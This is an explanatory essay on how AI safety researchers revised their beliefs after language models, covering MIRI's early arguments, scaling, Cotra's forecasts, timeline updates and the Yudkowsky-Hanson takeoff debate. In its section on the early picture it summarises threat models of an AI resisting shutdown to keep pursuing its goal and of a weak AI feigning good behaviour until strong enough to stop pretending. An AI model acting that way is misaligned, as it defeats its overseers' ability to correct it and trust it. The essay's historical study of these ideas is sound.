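# Did the AI Safety Community Change Its Beliefs in Response to Language Models?

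## What did AI safety researchers believe before language models?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent accidents and catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forum writers and laboratory staff who work on the catastrophic risks, including human extinction. Its founding arguments date from the 2000s, before language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It learns to predict text, and its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

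The early writers had imagined machines unlike language models, and people now disagree about whether the community changed its mind enough when language models arrived. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier reviewed a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic people in the field, and found both "persistently unable to update their priors". (A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence.) Collier herself worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Defenders of the community answer that some members publicly changed their minds a great deal.

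### Why surprise is a useful test

Probability theory has a standard rule for updating, which means changing how probable one thinks a claim is in response to evidence. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence was if the claim is true, divided by how likely it was if the claim is false. Someone who starts at 50% and sees evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false should drop to about 33%. If the evidence was equally likely either way, the person should not move. An unchanged belief can therefore reflect either stubbornness or correct reasoning, and telling which requires checking what the belief implied about the evidence.

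The worry is that the AI safety community might be an epistemic monoculture, a group whose members share beliefs because they share sources and social ties, so that errors go uncorrected. Agreement alone doesn't show this, since people also agree when they have all looked at the same good evidence. How people respond to surprising evidence is a better test. In a monoculture, most people defer, adopting beliefs because someone they trust holds them, so their views should stay the same until a respected figure's views change. If people reasoned their own way to a belief, their views should change at different times and by different amounts, because they had different reasons for holding it.

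There was reason for suspicion, because for many years very little had been written about AI risk. Yudkowsky (2006) reported in a draft book chapter on the subject that he could find no existing major works to cite. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, still had a similar complaint in an interview, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He said that, apart from one book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky's essays, there was very little writing on how an AI accident could become an existential catastrophe, and that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the resources committed because of them.

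In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, counted at least six distinct arguments for concern, any one of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. He wrote it after a conference where attendees gave very different reasons for their concern. If a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, he wrote, that is a warning sign of motivated thinking. He also argued that a worry can be sound even when the reasons for it look muddled. Someone worrying about nuclear weapons in the 1930s, for example, might have feared deliberate use, accidental launch, a runaway chain reaction or political instability.

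### The clusters

"The community" never had one view. It is easier to follow as four overlapping clusters.

The oldest group formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the institute's original mission was to build safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky then grew more worried about the risks and turned the institute towards them. MIRI has since become rather isolated, but Collier thinks most people in the field are probably there because of Yudkowsky in one way or another.

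A second group formed around Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and two of the people whose writing shaped its thinking, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Christiano co-wrote several papers of the mathematical kind that MIRI favoured, then developed a different approach now known as prosaic alignment, which is research on aligning AI built with existing machine-learning methods. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Cotra became known for forecasting when transformative AI might arrive.

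The safety teams inside AI companies, at first OpenAI and DeepMind and later Anthropic, mostly ran experiments on existing systems. A few university groups also worked on safety, but much of academic machine learning did not take artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) seriously as a near prospect. In the insider history *What just happened?*, Ngo gives an OpenAI paper on scaling laws much of the credit for getting academics to take that prospect seriously. Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's size, data and computing power and how well it predicts.

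People often moved between these clusters. For example, Christiano joined OpenAI, and Ngo moved there from DeepMind. The four clusters' opinions were therefore not independent, but researchers disagreed often enough that no one person's record represents everyone's.

### The picture from 2008 to 2019

When critics talk about what the community used to believe, they generally mean the MIRI picture. Yudkowsky set it out in blog posts and papers, mostly written between 2005 and 2008, and Bostrom presented it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The MIRI picture had five parts.

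AI safety researchers imagined a machine with an explicit goal that somebody had designed. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI created with specified motivations, and he compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy because researchers expected intelligence to emerge without being able to explain why it should. By Ngo's summary, the founding argument was that a superintelligent system would behave as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function (a numerical score over possible outcomes), since any other pattern of choice would be irrational. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom presented this as a claim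 about what is possible, and noted that it leaves open how hard a given goal would be to install. But he also guessed that an AI with a simple goal of that sort would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

Such a machine would then improve itself very fast. In *Hard takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, Yudkowsky compared the process to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. An AI that improves its own thinking gets better at making the next improvement. He expected this loop either to fizzle out or to "go FOOM", his term for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours in which one system becomes far more capable than everything else. He thought steady improvement at a pace people could follow was unlikely. In a list of his positions reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he wrote that his argument would still hold if the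 takeoff took two years.

AI safety researchers believed that human values would be very hard to write down. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would hold "almost nothing of worth". Programmers might misunderstand their own code, so that the AI did something they never intended, or they might build exactly what they intended and find that it was the wrong thing to want. On this view, English phrases such as "make people happy" were inadequate as a specification, and testing could not guarantee that the AI had acquired the intended values. Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what humanity would want on reflection. Researchers later disagreed about whether he thought the hard part was getting the machine to understand human values or getting it to care about them.

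AI safety researchers believed that nearly any goal would lead an AI to pursue power. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. For example, an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stay on even though it has no fear of death, because it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a later version of itself that cared about something else would stop calculating. Bostrom listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others can trust its promises.

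Yudkowsky also thought that theory had to come before construction, and his model was chip design. Engineers can't patch a chip's 155 million transistors after manufacture, so they use machine-checked proof to show that the design works. He hoped an AI could verify changes to its own code in the same way, with a guarantee that would have to hold through a billion self-modifications in a row. This idea led to agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on ideal reasoning and agency that is meant to apply to any powerful AI. Ngo recalls that Soares described MIRI's method in 2015 as asking what would remain unsolved even if the problem were far easier.

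These beliefs did not include a date for when such AI would arrive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its introduction to the subject, MIRI declined to forecast one.

The parts of the argument also depended on one another. Tom Adamczewski, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, traced these connections in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). Bostrom's book assumed a sudden jump in AI ability, and other claims depended on this: that one system could gain a decisive lead over the whole world, that nobody could fix alignment by trial and error, and that a weak AI would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Without the jump, one would expect to catch less capable systems trying to deceive people and doing it badly. So anyone who stopped assuming a sudden jump also needed to reconsider these other claims.

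### Early dissent

Several people inside or close to the field rejected parts of the picture well before there was a language model worth arguing about:

- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in 2008 that powerful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which makes a takeover by one small project unlikely.
- Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world quickly but continuously, and he thought AGI might come from existing methods with no new theory of intelligence.
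- Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputed that advanced AI had to be a utility maximiser and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services, each with a bounded task.
- Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also doubted the argument from utility functions and suggested asking how goal-directed a system is, meaning how persistently it pursues outcomes across different situations.

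In 2008, a commenter under *Hard takeoff* made what may be the most prescient objection. The commenter complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect a mind written mostly in code. A real one would more likely have a small program and a vast number of learned coefficients ("think bayesian or neural networks"), the commenter argued, and would find them very hard to rewrite for its own benefit.

Adamczewski found that by 2019 Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher in the field, had already dropped the sudden jump from their case for concern, though they still saw alignment as the source of the danger. Language models did not cause that change. The fair baseline for scoring each belief is therefore what people believed just before GPT-3, when part of the community had already moved away from the views of 2008.

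### The evidence that arrived

- 2020, GPT-3. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples.
- November 2022, ChatGPT. Further training on human ratings turned a text predictor into a polite assistant that anybody could use, and by Ngo's account no earlier product had grown so fast.
- March 2023, GPT-4. One general model did well on law, medicine and science exams written for people, without separate training for each.
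- 2024 to 2025, reasoning models and agents. Models that wrote out long chains of steps before answering became far better at mathematics and programming, and developers began handing them whole tasks to carry out with software tools.
- Late 2026. Agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

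The development of language models bears on every part of these earlier beliefs. Nobody wrote a utility function for GPT-3. Its successors improved in public over several years, and people did most of the work for most of that time. These models learned a good deal about human morality from human writing, and their makers developed them through experiments rather than by proving theorems. But none of the models released so far is a superintelligence, which is what the earlier arguments were about. Much of the later disagreement is about how far evidence from these models applies to superintelligence.

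Researchers may have responded to language models in one of three ways for each belief. They may have changed their minds, and the timing shows whether they did so after a model release or after a famous person's announcement. They may have kept the belief with reasons, because they can explain why the new evidence was about as likely on their view as on their critics'. Or they may have kept it without such reasons, either by repeating the old argument and ignoring the new evidence, or by switching to a new argument for the same conclusion.

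It takes some care to tell the last two apart, as Collier's main example shows. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would craft an AI and expected its values to warp as it improved itself. In 2025 he and Soares argued that AI will have alien values because companies grow it through training and cannot write morals into it by hand. To Collier, this is the same conclusion with a new argument. She expects them to answer that the essential dynamics of superintelligence never depended on the architecture, and she asks why they then devote a chapter to how current systems are made. But the argument is not entirely new. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft already described how people could cause a catastrophe by accumulating working algorithms that nobody deeply understands, while feeling sure the result will be friendly.

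## Did views change on neural networks and the arrival date of general AI?

Companies did go on to build AI out of algorithms that nobody deeply understands, namely neural networks. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to get that far. His 2008 Overcoming Bias post "Logical or Connectionist AI?" made fun of people who still treated them as revolutionary. (Connectionism is the older name for neural network research.) He pointed out that neural networks too had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, and added in the comments, "I'm no fan of neurons". In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

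He publicly admitted the mistake soon after a model exposed it. People still argue about exactly what he got wrong and how many of his other beliefs the mistake undermines.

### What the mistake was

Jacob Cannell, who had argued for neural networks on the same forums for years, accuses the community of anti-neural-network "groupthink" and says it undermines much of what the community concluded about AI safety. Defenders often answer that Yudkowsky merely thought other approaches would be safer. Cannell says this defense doesn't help much if no other approach could have worked. He later explained that he meant people who still take their core beliefs about AI from old blog posts instead of the research on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers).

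Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who follows AI research closely, thinks the mistake was much smaller. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. Yudkowsky objected mainly that they were black boxes, which nobody could make safe enough to trust with power over humanity, and Gwern thinks that is still true. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky was wrong only about the timing, as were Gwern himself and nearly everyone else. In 2008, even the most enthusiastic promoters of neural networks had little better to show than a program that recognised handwritten digits.

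Yudkowsky made the safety objection early, in his 2006 draft chapter. He complained that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent, and he feared that the field would accumulate powerful techniques that were useless for building a safe AI. In the 2008 post he did not repeat that objection, and he called a neural network "more analyzable" than the logic-based programs of the day because more of the real thinking went on inside the computer, where he could look at it.

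Gwern's claim about timing holds up less well. In other posts from those years Yudkowsky doubted that standard neural networks would produce intelligence at all. He wrote that such a network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that people who build one and wait for intelligence to emerge will find that nothing happens. He also misjudged how people would build general AI, which is a different mistake from misjudging when it would arrive. He told Fridman, in a passage that a listener transcribed under *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, that he had expected "a final discovery" after the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, to lead to something more clearly general. Instead OpenAI had probably put about 20 times as much computation into much the same design and got a model on the threshold of general intelligence.

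The 2008 post has held up fairly well on dates. Yudkowsky wrote that people who thought they could ignore safety because AI was 30 years away (that is, in 2038) had "moldy jello in their skulls".

In the 2008 post, he wrote that symbolic AI, the older method of programming a machine with explicit facts and logical rules, would never reach general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. Some critics nonetheless remember him as its champion. He objected to the inference that neural networks must be the answer because logic had failed. He praised a running robot with a network of about 20 artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation, because its builders knew exactly how it worked. He wanted people to understand the machines they built, and he seems to have assumed that nobody would get very far without that understanding.

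Gwern is right that many people besides Yudkowsky were wrong. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might be thousands of years off. Aaronson changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw what the models could do, and took a temporary job at OpenAI. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, commented on the post that in 2010 the theory seemed to rule out such progress with any method then in sight. But the fact that others were wrong is a weaker defence of Yudkowsky than it looks, because he was asking people to trust his judgement about AI over that of most AI researchers, and on this question his judgement was no better than theirs.

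Whether Cannell is right depends on which of the other conclusions he means. A commenter under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explained how the mistake bears on one of them. Yudkowsky pictured the brain as an inefficient collection of special-purpose parts, which left a clever program a lot of room to leap past it. If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made three times larger, and people owe most of their abilities to language and culture, a sudden leap looks less likely. So the mistake counts against a very fast takeoff, but not against the worry that nobody can check an opaque system's goals. The success of neural networks gives people more reason to have that worry.

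### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern made his own concession in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), three years before Yudkowsky's. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that intelligence comes from simple artificial neurons and a simple learning rule, applied to enough varied data with enough computation. Under this hypothesis, a network will develop reasoning and planning because they help it do its task, so researchers don't need to invent a separate mechanism for either.

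Gwern explained why predicting text should require this by counting bits, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. One that has learned that *e* is more common than *z* needs about 5, and one that has learned which words exist needs 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, a model's sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7. The gap between 2 bits and 0.7 consists of rare, hard cases, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether someone in a story who died ten sentences ago can now speak. A model can get those right reliably only if it has learned relevant facts, such as that freezers keep food frozen and that dead people can't speak.

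Gwern had known this argument for years and never found it convincing. He thought the model might need more text than exists, or an impossibly large computer. He had been highly sceptical of the idea since 2004.

What changed his mind was GPT-3. OpenAI made it 117 times larger than GPT-2 on nearly the same design, and Gwern had thought that the gains might run out at around that size. They didn't. Gwern used OpenAI's scaling law for a model's prediction error, or loss:

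loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation spent on training, in units of a petaflop/s-day (a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day). GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more would bring it down to about 1.24. Nobody could say what new abilities a drop of that size would bring. But nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn new tasks from examples either, and the curve had not begun to flatten. "I was wrong and they were right," Gwern wrote.

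The early believers in scaling were a small group. Decades earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected the growth of computing power and concluded that the first systems approaching human ability would become feasible in the 2020s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s on similar grounds, though Gwern says half of Legg's confidence came from neuroscience discoveries that turned out not to matter much. Gwern thought most of DeepMind still expected to have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time. At OpenAI, the believers included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had seen the scaling curves and bet the company's money that they would continue. Amodei had led safety research there, so some of the earliest believers were members of the AI safety community.

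People drew different lessons from the GPT-3 results. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a LessWrong contributor predicted that bigger models would be useful but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that they would achieve little through abstract reasoning. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern reported that performance was still following the same scaling curves and that DeepMind and Google had taken up scaling too. By 2026, AI was proving theorems, so the prediction about abstract reasoning had plainly failed.

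The sceptic was partly right, because later progress took more than additional text prediction. Much of the later gain in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for getting answers right, and from letting models reason at length before answering. When GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that OpenAI had probably not built it on a much better text predictor. He took this as some evidence that the company now saw weak returns from training on text prediction compared with reinforcement learning.

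### Cotra's biological anchors

MIRI had declined to forecast a date for general AI, but Cotra forecast one in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. She explained in an AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that AI counts as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

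Her method more or less assumes the scaling hypothesis. If computation is what matters, the arrival date depends on how much computation a transformative model needs and how soon someone can afford it.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such an AI, so Cotra based her guesses on biology. These are the "anchors" of the title. One was the computation a human brain performs. The highest was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived, since evolution needed that much to produce people. She also had to guess how long the AI would have to act before learning how well it had done, because a model that gets feedback after seconds takes much less computation to train than one that has to wait for years. She gave each guess a weight and combined them.

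She then projected how much computation developers could afford, based on the growth in their spending and the falling price of computing. She also allowed for algorithmic progress, which lets researchers get the same result with less computation. Multiplying these three factors gives the growth in "effective" computation. The median date was around 2050.

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI forward by a decade, to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now set a lower bar for what would count as transformative, she thought training with quick feedback might be enough, and progress had surprised her. She also weighed possible regulation and the enormous investments required, which favored later dates. Because part of the change came from the lower bar, the whole decade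 can't be attributed to evidence from language models. When Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, a reader worried that the headline would make people think they were safe until 2040.

The new evidence was mixed. Earlier in 2022 DeepMind had published its Chinchilla result, which showed that developers should increase training data as fast as they increase the size of the model. Cotra's report had assumed that data could grow more slowly. Some readers of her revision thought the result should shorten her timelines, because a model smaller than a brain might be enough if it had enough data. Another reader thought it might lengthen them, because her median model would need about 22 trillion pieces of data and the public supply of text was perhaps 3.2 trillion.

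Cotra's largest error, which her 2022 revision didn't fix, was underestimating how fast algorithms improve. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but couldn't aim at a model that didn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard, new tasks than on old, easy ones.

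Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was closer to 10.7-fold, and the difference compounds. A trillionfold gap, for example, would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Her colleague Tom Davidson had updated the model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030.

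At least two people noticed this weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities she was very unsure of. He was right about the overconfidence too, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely.

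Yudkowsky had dismissed Cotra's whole approach because he expected a new paradigm to make her calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm has appeared and progress has been about as smooth as Cotra assumed, but Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. Her forecast was still much more useful than his, because she had written down her assumptions and other people could find the bad one.

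A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter suggested that a forecaster with that much freedom could drift towards whatever date is socially acceptable, but admitted to having no proof of this. Cotra's revision did move in the direction the evidence supported, but much less than the trend in the evidence warranted. Whether other people simply copied her number is a separate question.

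### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

For a while, the community's predicted dates for general AI only got earlier. That was a problem, because forecasters who can guess the direction of their next revision should already have made it. In 2025, however, the dates moved later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that timelines shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, lengthened later in 2025, and shortened again in early 2026, while AI itself kept getting a bit more useful every month.

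The clearest example is the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of general AI was 2027 when he started writing the scenario and 2028 when it was published. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group checked its forecasts for that year and found that progress had been slower than predicted. At the observed pace, the scenario's takeoff would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By then, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

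Their forecasts then began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. This milestone arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the mid-year *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved their forecasts slightly earlier again and said they felt more confident, having rebuilt their model on better evidence.

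These revisions are small compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty. In one forecast, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

Greenblatt also revised his forecast in both directions. In 2025 he relied on time horizons, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long they take human experts. He calculated that if the horizon doubled every 170 days, then in about four years models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. This lowered his estimate of the chance that general AI would arrive within three years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be decidedly faster.

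Greenblatt didn't simply follow whoever had the shortest timeline, either. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he put the chance of its coming true at about 6%.

Cotra, who now works at METR, reviews her own forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. For 2025, she had expected somewhat better benchmark results than the models achieved and far less revenue than the companies earned. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year there was a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development, and a 5% chance that it would outperform the top human experts across the board. By March, her 2026 forecasts for software engineering already looked much too cautious, which led her to write *I underestimated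 AI capabilities again* (2026).

### Outside forecasters

AI Impacts, a research group in the AI safety community that Katja Grace co-founded, has surveyed people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Most respondents are not part of the AI safety community. In 2016, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. In the summer of 2022, after the release of GPT-3, the median date had moved only one year, to 2060. By the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047.

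The forecasts in these surveys depended heavily on the question. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, and the answers were 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Adamczewski, who traced the shifting arguments for AI risk in 2019, later combined the two questions from the 2023 survey and estimated that the typical expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave it less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

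*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
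|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Economy doubles every 2.5 years | about 2050 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | about 2040 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Summer 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2025 | AI company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | late 2029 |
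| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | The same | mid-2028 |
| Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

Kokotajlo and the Institute's panel give different dates partly because they are forecasting different milestones. An AI could replace every programmer at Anthropic without being able to do a lawyer's job well. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo expects automated coders to speed up AI research and other abilities to follow within a few years. Anyone who accepted both that and his date for automated coders could hardly forecast 2050 for the broader milestone.

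The AI safety community changed its views before the surveyed researchers did. Gwern changed his mind in 2020 because of GPT-3, and Cotra published her revision almost four months before ChatGPT was released. The surveyed researchers had also seen GPT-3, but they changed their forecasts only after chatbots had become widely discussed. It is less clear who changed their forecasts more. The researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier and Cotra's moved 10 years earlier, but the researchers had started from a later date. Each reduced the expected wait by a little under two-fifths.

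Nobody has reached any of these milestones yet, so it is too early to judge the median forecasts. On shorter-term forecasts, people who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate. In a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, the researcher Ege Erdil, who had the longest timelines of the three, imagined that individual AI labs might be earning around $30 billion a year in ten years. Leading labs had passed that rate by 2026. Cotra and Greenblatt both found in 2026 that their forecasts of AI's programming ability had been too cautious. But progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continued difficulty running a business as one reason for caution.

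## Did views change on how fast AI would improve?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which is a separate question from when it reaches human ability. Scott Alexander explained why takeoff speed matters in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to finish the theory of alignment beforehand, with no trial and error. A gradual takeoff would let them test systems slightly weaker than people and give governments time to notice, but it would be harder for anyone to steer because many companies and states would be involved.

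### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that a single project, a "brain in a box in a basement", could find the right design and outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together, with no project far ahead of the others.

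This disagreement rested on several smaller ones. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the day from human-level AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. Hanson thought big insights were rare and expected thousands of small ones. Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. If so, an AI in a basement would not need anyone to build more hardware. Hanson thought AI succeeded when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

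They also disagreed about what Hanson called content, meaning the knowledge and habits that people have built up over thousands of years. Hanson thought this was most of what makes people powerful. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a better design could quickly work out much of it on its own. He also expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they had learned, which would let a leader stay ahead. Hanson replied that every new technology starts out with many designs and then settles on one, after which sharing becomes easy.

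In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, went through roughly 700 pages of the debate and later material to see who had been right. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
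| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, once designs converged | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Would progress depend on huge amounts of computation? | No | To a large extent | Hanson |
| Would AI need human knowledge? | Not much | A great deal | Unclear |
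| Would progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No | Depends on the reading |

By this count Hanson did a little better. 1a3orn put the most weight on computation, and the verdict on that question is hard to dispute. Between 2012 and 2020 the computation that developers used for training doubled about every six months, and most of the gains depended on it. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that researchers had needed so much computation because of their own cognitive limits. That might be true, but it is consistent with almost any amount of computation. Some readers defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that a small language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that the small models were much dumber than the large ones and that Yudkowsky had been talking about a mind that could learn, which takes far more computation than running a finished model.

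Hanson's win on sharing is less secure. 1a3orn noted that people can merge two image models by averaging their numbers, but commenters replied that this works only if the models began training from the same starting point. Nobody can directly transfer the knowledge of one company's language model into another's, and companies mostly train each new model from scratch. But hobbyists were already training small models on GPT-4's answers, so knowledge can pass from one model to another as ordinary text. Hanson's other win on this subject is much clearer, because a better version of the transformer, for example, helps with speech, images and text, whoever invented it.

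Hanson was also wrong about what kind of AI would spread. He admired Cyc because its builders were entering knowledge by hand, and some readers thought his view implied deep learning could not work. Someone who believed him in 2008 would have expected AI to spread gradually through many companies, but would have been amazed that a single simple network could write poems and computer programs.

Yudkowsky has claimed credit for this last point. He told Ngo that he had argued in the debate that a simple design could work across many fields, and had given the example that people design cars without having a part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did say that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but a very complicated machine could do that too.

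The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge has favoured Hanson at some times and Yudkowsky at others. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a defeat for Hanson. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models later favoured Hanson's view, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written. More recently, models have become much better at mathematics and programming by practising on problems with checkable answers. This is a little closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, although the models still start from human text.

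Readers disagreed about so many of these verdicts that one compared the predictions to astrology. If people can't agree on whether a prediction by either man came true, it was probably too vague to count as a forecast.

### What Christiano meant by "slow"

Christiano took over defending the gradualist view in 2018, with a definition that was much easier to check. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A reader pointed out that the four years must end before the one year begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would satisfy the definition.

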